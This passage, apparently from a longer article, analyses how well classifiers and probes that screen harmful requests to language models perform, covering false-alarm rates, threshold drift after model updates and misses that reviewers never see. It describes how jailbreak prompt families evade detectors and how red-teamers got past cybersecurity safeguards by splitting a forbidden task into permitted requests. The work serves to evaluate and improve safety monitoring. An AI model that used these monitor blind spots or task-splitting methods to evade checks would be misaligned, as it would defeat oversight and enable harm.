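Whether 7% precision is good enough depends on what a flag leads to, since the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If every flag sent a report to the police, they would receive the names of about twelve innocent people for each guilty one. If a flag only sends the request to a human reviewer, 7% may be acceptable. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the harmful requests they read and wrongly confirm 5% of the benign ones. They would pass on 720 harmful requests and about 500 benign ones, which raises precision to 59% but requires them to read 9,990 benign requests.

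### Why the AUC hides the region that matters

The AUC is the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to it. The classifiers with d′ values of 3.17 and 3.93 have AUCs of 0.987 and 0.997. Few readers would notice that difference, but the first classifier produces ten times as many false alarms as the second for the same hits.

Two classifiers with the same AUC can also have very different hit rates at low false-alarm rates. The three hypothetical classifiers below all have an AUC of 0.95 and differ only in the slope of the z-ROC.

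| z-ROC slope | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 5% |

Real scores can depart even further from the equal-spread model. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a language model's activations or gradients, on four open chat models. For harmful examples, they used twelve families of published prompts designed to get past safety training. On one family, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.942 with Llama-2. At a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, it caught 11.4% of those prompts, compared with the 73% or so expected under equal spreads. At a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, which meant eleven more false alarms among 500 benign prompts, it caught all of them, because the prompts it had missed had scores bunched just below the first threshold.

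At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of the harmful prompts on any model, averaged over the twelve families, although average AUCs reached 0.962. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each family's hit rate at a stated low false-alarm rate, with AUC only as a supplement.

Improving detection of one family of harmful prompts can reduce detection of others. MTK compares each new prompt with a bank of known harmful and benign examples. On Llama-3, replacing some of the harmful examples with ones resembling a family that MTK had missed raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of the target family.

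Low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. A test with 500 benign prompts would produce about five false alarms at a rate of 1%, and usually none at 0.1%. Mislabelled prompts also distort low rates proportionally more than high ones. If 0.5% of the supposedly benign prompts are harmful and a detector catches 80% of those, they add 0.4 percentage points to its apparent false-alarm rate. That is a minor error when the true rate is 15%, but it would make a true rate of 0.1% look five times as high.

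### Thresholds set on curated prompts

To set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, an evaluator scores a collection of benign prompts and chooses the score that 5% of them exceed. The rate stays the same in deployment only if real users' benign prompts have a similar distribution of scores.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds in this way on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied them to two collections of prompts from real users. On Llama-2, MTK's false-alarm rate was 23.6% on the first collection and 20.0% on the second, instead of 5%. On the other three models, its rate on the first collection ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. On the second collection, the rate was above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, counting as a detector a simple baseline that only measures how improbable the text is.

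A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise because it depends on roughly the ten highest scores. But the researchers calculated that chance should rarely push the true rate of false alarms above about 9%. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts also gave fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold did. One cause, specific to this design, was that MTK's bank of benign examples included other Dolly prompts. MTK therefore gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for other prompts.

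When the researchers reset the threshold using real users' prompts, MTK's false-alarm rate on Llama-2 fell from nearly a quarter of innocent users to 5.4%, but its average hit rate also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%. The original hit rate was that high only because the detector was flagging so many innocent users.

d′ falls from 2.53 to 1.78 between these two operating points, even though only the threshold changed. This distortion is like the one on QuestBench, but in the opposite direction. The slope between the points is 1.8, which is above the range measured in the earlier experiments, although averaging over twelve families makes it approximate.

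A threshold can also miss too much harm when a classifier moves to a new kind of task. Karne and Balaji set three guard classifiers to flag 1% of 10,000 benign chat prompts, then used them to screen instructions to robots. The guards flagged none of the 51 harmless instructions and 92% to 98% of the bluntly harmful ones, but at most 6% of those that only implied harm. Lower thresholds, set on benign robot instructions, caught only some of the missed harm. At false-alarm rates of 1% to 3%, the robot still carried out 50% to 90% of the implied-harm tasks without a flag. Reducing that share below 50% for most of the guards meant flagging about 10% of benign instructions. The remaining misses are therefore a failure of discrimination, and no threshold would remove them without many more false alarms.

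### When the model underneath changes

A probe reads the activations of a particular model, so replacing the model can change every score even if the users and the threshold stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on one version of a model, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the next version. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

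In the worst case, the probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after the update and its hit rate rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, while its AUC fell by only 0.0058. On z-transformed axes, the slope between the two operating points is about 0.8, as one would expect if the update had in effect lowered the threshold. If one in 1,000 requests were harmful, precision would fall from 3.8% to 0.5%, and the number of flags per million requests would rise from about 10,500 to about 152,000.

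One update had the opposite effect. Between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the false-alarm rate fell to roughly a twentieth of its earlier value and the hit rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC again hardly changed. This failure is more dangerous because nobody complains about it. Users notice when a service starts blocking harmless requests, but a sudden fall in flags could easily be mistaken for good news.

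The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine updates in the study's first phase, but in only two of nine in the second. Most first-phase updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. The second phase mostly covered updates from one chat model to another, which are closer to the updates a deployed system receives. The phases also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. Even in the second phase, a third of the updates at least doubled or halved the false-alarm rate.

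Checking the AUC after an update would have missed almost all of these failures. Across all the layers tested in the first phase, a rule based on the AUC detected 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. A second check, which needs no labelled harmful prompts, scored a stored set of benign prompts with the old and new models and estimated how the share above the threshold had changed. It detected 91.8% of the same cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others.

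A simple repair is to reset the threshold using stored benign prompts. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 of these prompts with the new model and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. In all nine first-phase cases, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. The reset doesn't guarantee the old hit rate. In the worst case above, the hit rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

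The stored prompts must be reliably benign and resemble real use. If ten of the 1,000 are harmful prompts with very high scores, they take up the whole 1% allowance and push the threshold above every benign prompt. When this happened, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. If the stored prompts are tidy instructions like Dolly's, resetting the threshold restores the intended rate on similar prompts, but not on live traffic.

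A developer may have to repeat this check often. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) launched the company's most capable public model, and only five months later its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the second update to that model.

### Refusal rates in a 2026 system card

For each model, Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the share of harmful requests for which the reply did not assist the harm (H) and the share of benign requests that the model refused (FA). Both sets of prompts cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages, so we can estimate a rough d′, although the prompts are not matched pairs. The table gives H and FA as percentages. "API" means the model without a system prompt, and "claude.ai" means the consumer product with its usual system prompt.

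| Model | API: H / FA | d′ | c | claude.ai: H / FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 / 0 | – | – | 99.53 / 0.34 | 5.30 | +0.05 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 / 0.01 | 5.59 | +0.92 | 99.54 / 0.59 | 5.12 | −0.04 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 / 0.09 | 4.91 | +0.66 | 98.54 / 0.47 | 4.78 | +0.21 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 / 0.59 | 4.35 | +0.34 | 99.20 / 1.54 | 4.57 | −0.12 |

Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt with improving Fable 5.1's handling of harmful requests. All four models also refused more benign requests with the system prompt. For the three models with a d′ both with and without the prompt, c moved by 0.45 to 0.96 towards refusing, while d′ fell in two and rose in one. A lower threshold for refusing explains most of the change, as in the experiments on system prompts. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, since the false-refusal rate stayed below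 2%.

The d′ values are far higher than those from matched pairs, but the cases are also easier. Anthropic describes these prompts as clearly harmful or clearly benign. The d′ for Fable 5 on the API is especially uncertain because it depends on a false-refusal rate of 0.01% (±0.01%).

A reply can also refuse a request and still be graded harmful. On the API, Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless rate in the table and no false refusals. Most of its gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic's graders counted many such replies as failures even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have given the same replies a higher hit rate.

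These rates can't be used directly to calculate precision in deployment, because the benign test prompts all concern sensitive subjects and most real requests don't. Suppose 2% of benign requests resemble the test prompts and the model never refuses the rest. A false-refusal rate of 0.34% on the test then means the model refuses about 0.007% of all benign requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, precision would be about 94%, compared with 23% if every benign request were as sensitive as those in the test. The hit rate in deployment is probably lower than on the test, because people with harmful intentions don't always make clearly harmful requests.

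### Flag rates on real traffic

Anthropic ran those tests without the classifiers that monitor the deployed model, and the classifiers' figures are reported in different units. In 2025, the company reported that its first constitutional classifiers, guard models trained from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported that their successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, had a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or 500 refusals per million requests. If ten requests in that million were real attempts to build a weapon and the classifier caught them all, its precision would be 2%.

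Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That ceiling is a hundred times 0.05%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and the safeguards triggered independently on each, a rate of 5% per session would be about 0.26% per request. The newer safeguards also cover much more, including large parts of ordinary biology and cybersecurity.

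The 0.05% and 5% flag rates aren't enough to calculate d′, because neither comes with a hit rate for the same traffic. But when nearly all traffic is benign, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the total flag rate, so each figure gives a rough upper limit on false alarms.

Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier blocks a use it was not intended to block. The classifiers are intended to block some dual-use work, meaning work that could serve good or bad ends, whoever asks for it. Flagging an honest virologist's request for such work is therefore correct under the policy, but would be a false alarm in a test of wrongdoing discrimination.

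A change in flag rates alone is hard to interpret, as Anthropic's biology classifier shows. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should catch and retrained the classifier. In testing, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic attributes this partly to the classifier better distinguishing benign from dual-use requests, and found that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. But the announcement includes no hit rate from before or after the change, and a higher threshold or a narrower definition of what to block could also have produced the drop.

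Diverting a request inconveniences an honest user less than refusing it, which justifies a lower threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that without a safeguard that triggers about 5% of the time, users would have had no access to Fable at all. He still wants Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then 0.1%, because the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

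The closest thing to a matched field test is in the September card. Anthropic sampled real user requests for help finding software vulnerabilities and had a language model grade them. It then measured how often the safeguards blocked requests to search compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique, and requests to search source code, which is more often a defender's. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the source-code requests than Fable 5 did. Sonnet 5 failed to block all of the compiled-program requests, which a test of false alarms alone would not have revealed. Because both kinds of request come from the same sampling process, their block rates could give a d′. This d′ would measure how well the safeguards follow the policy's distinction, not how well they identify criminals. Anthropic acknowledges that some people search compiled programs for innocent reasons.

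### Misses that nobody labels

Anthropic drew that sample from requests that its monitoring probes detected. Because the sample excludes requests the probes missed, the results probably overstate the share of all such traffic that the safeguards cover.

The same problem affects any service that reviews only the requests it flags. Reviewers can count the mistakes among those requests, which gives the precision and a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. They never see the harmful requests that the classifier let through, so they can't calculate the hit rate. In the first example, reviewers would find 800 harmful requests whether the classifier had missed 200 or 20,000.

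Reviewing a small random sample of unflagged requests is nearly useless for estimating misses, because so few of those requests are harmful. The classifier in the example leaves 989,210 requests unflagged, of which 200 are harmful, or about one in 5,000. A sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. At the 95% confidence level, that result would be consistent with up to about 3,600 misses, and so a hit rate as low as 18%. To find ten misses, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 private requests.

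Reviewers can find more missed requests by sampling just below the threshold. Under the equal-spread model, the next 1% of traffic by score contains about 67 of the 200 missed requests, so a sample of 1,000 requests from that band would include about seven. An evaluator who samples each score band at a known rate can weight the results to estimate the total number of missed requests. But missed requests that the classifier scored as completely innocent, including the best-disguised ones, remain almost impossible to find this way.

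Reviewers' errors can also inflate the estimated miss rate. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of benign requests as harmful, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests will produce about ten apparent misses when the true average is 0.2, making the estimate about fifty times too high. Automated graders can read far more requests than people can, but they may make this problem worse. When Tehabsim and colleagues examined 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of giving usable help. People should therefore recheck every apparent miss before calculating a rate.

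A second monitor offers another way to estimate the first classifier's hit rate. If the second monitor finds 500 harmful requests and the first classifier had flagged 450 of them, the estimated hit rate is 90%. The true rate in the example is 80%, and the estimate is too high because the two monitors tend to miss the same requests. Karne's work on softer wording gives good reason to expect this overlap, since indirect requests weakened both the model's refusals and the internal signal that a probe would read.

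Testers can avoid the labelling problem by sending harmful requests of their own. This proves that particular misses exist, but the hit rate applies only to the kinds of request the testers thought of. One outside team spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed them and found that in ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that its policy allowed. Four of the ten led to a working attack, each time with the help of a second, weaker model. A reviewer who read those requests one at a time would have labelled them all benign, so a count of missed requests would have left them all out.
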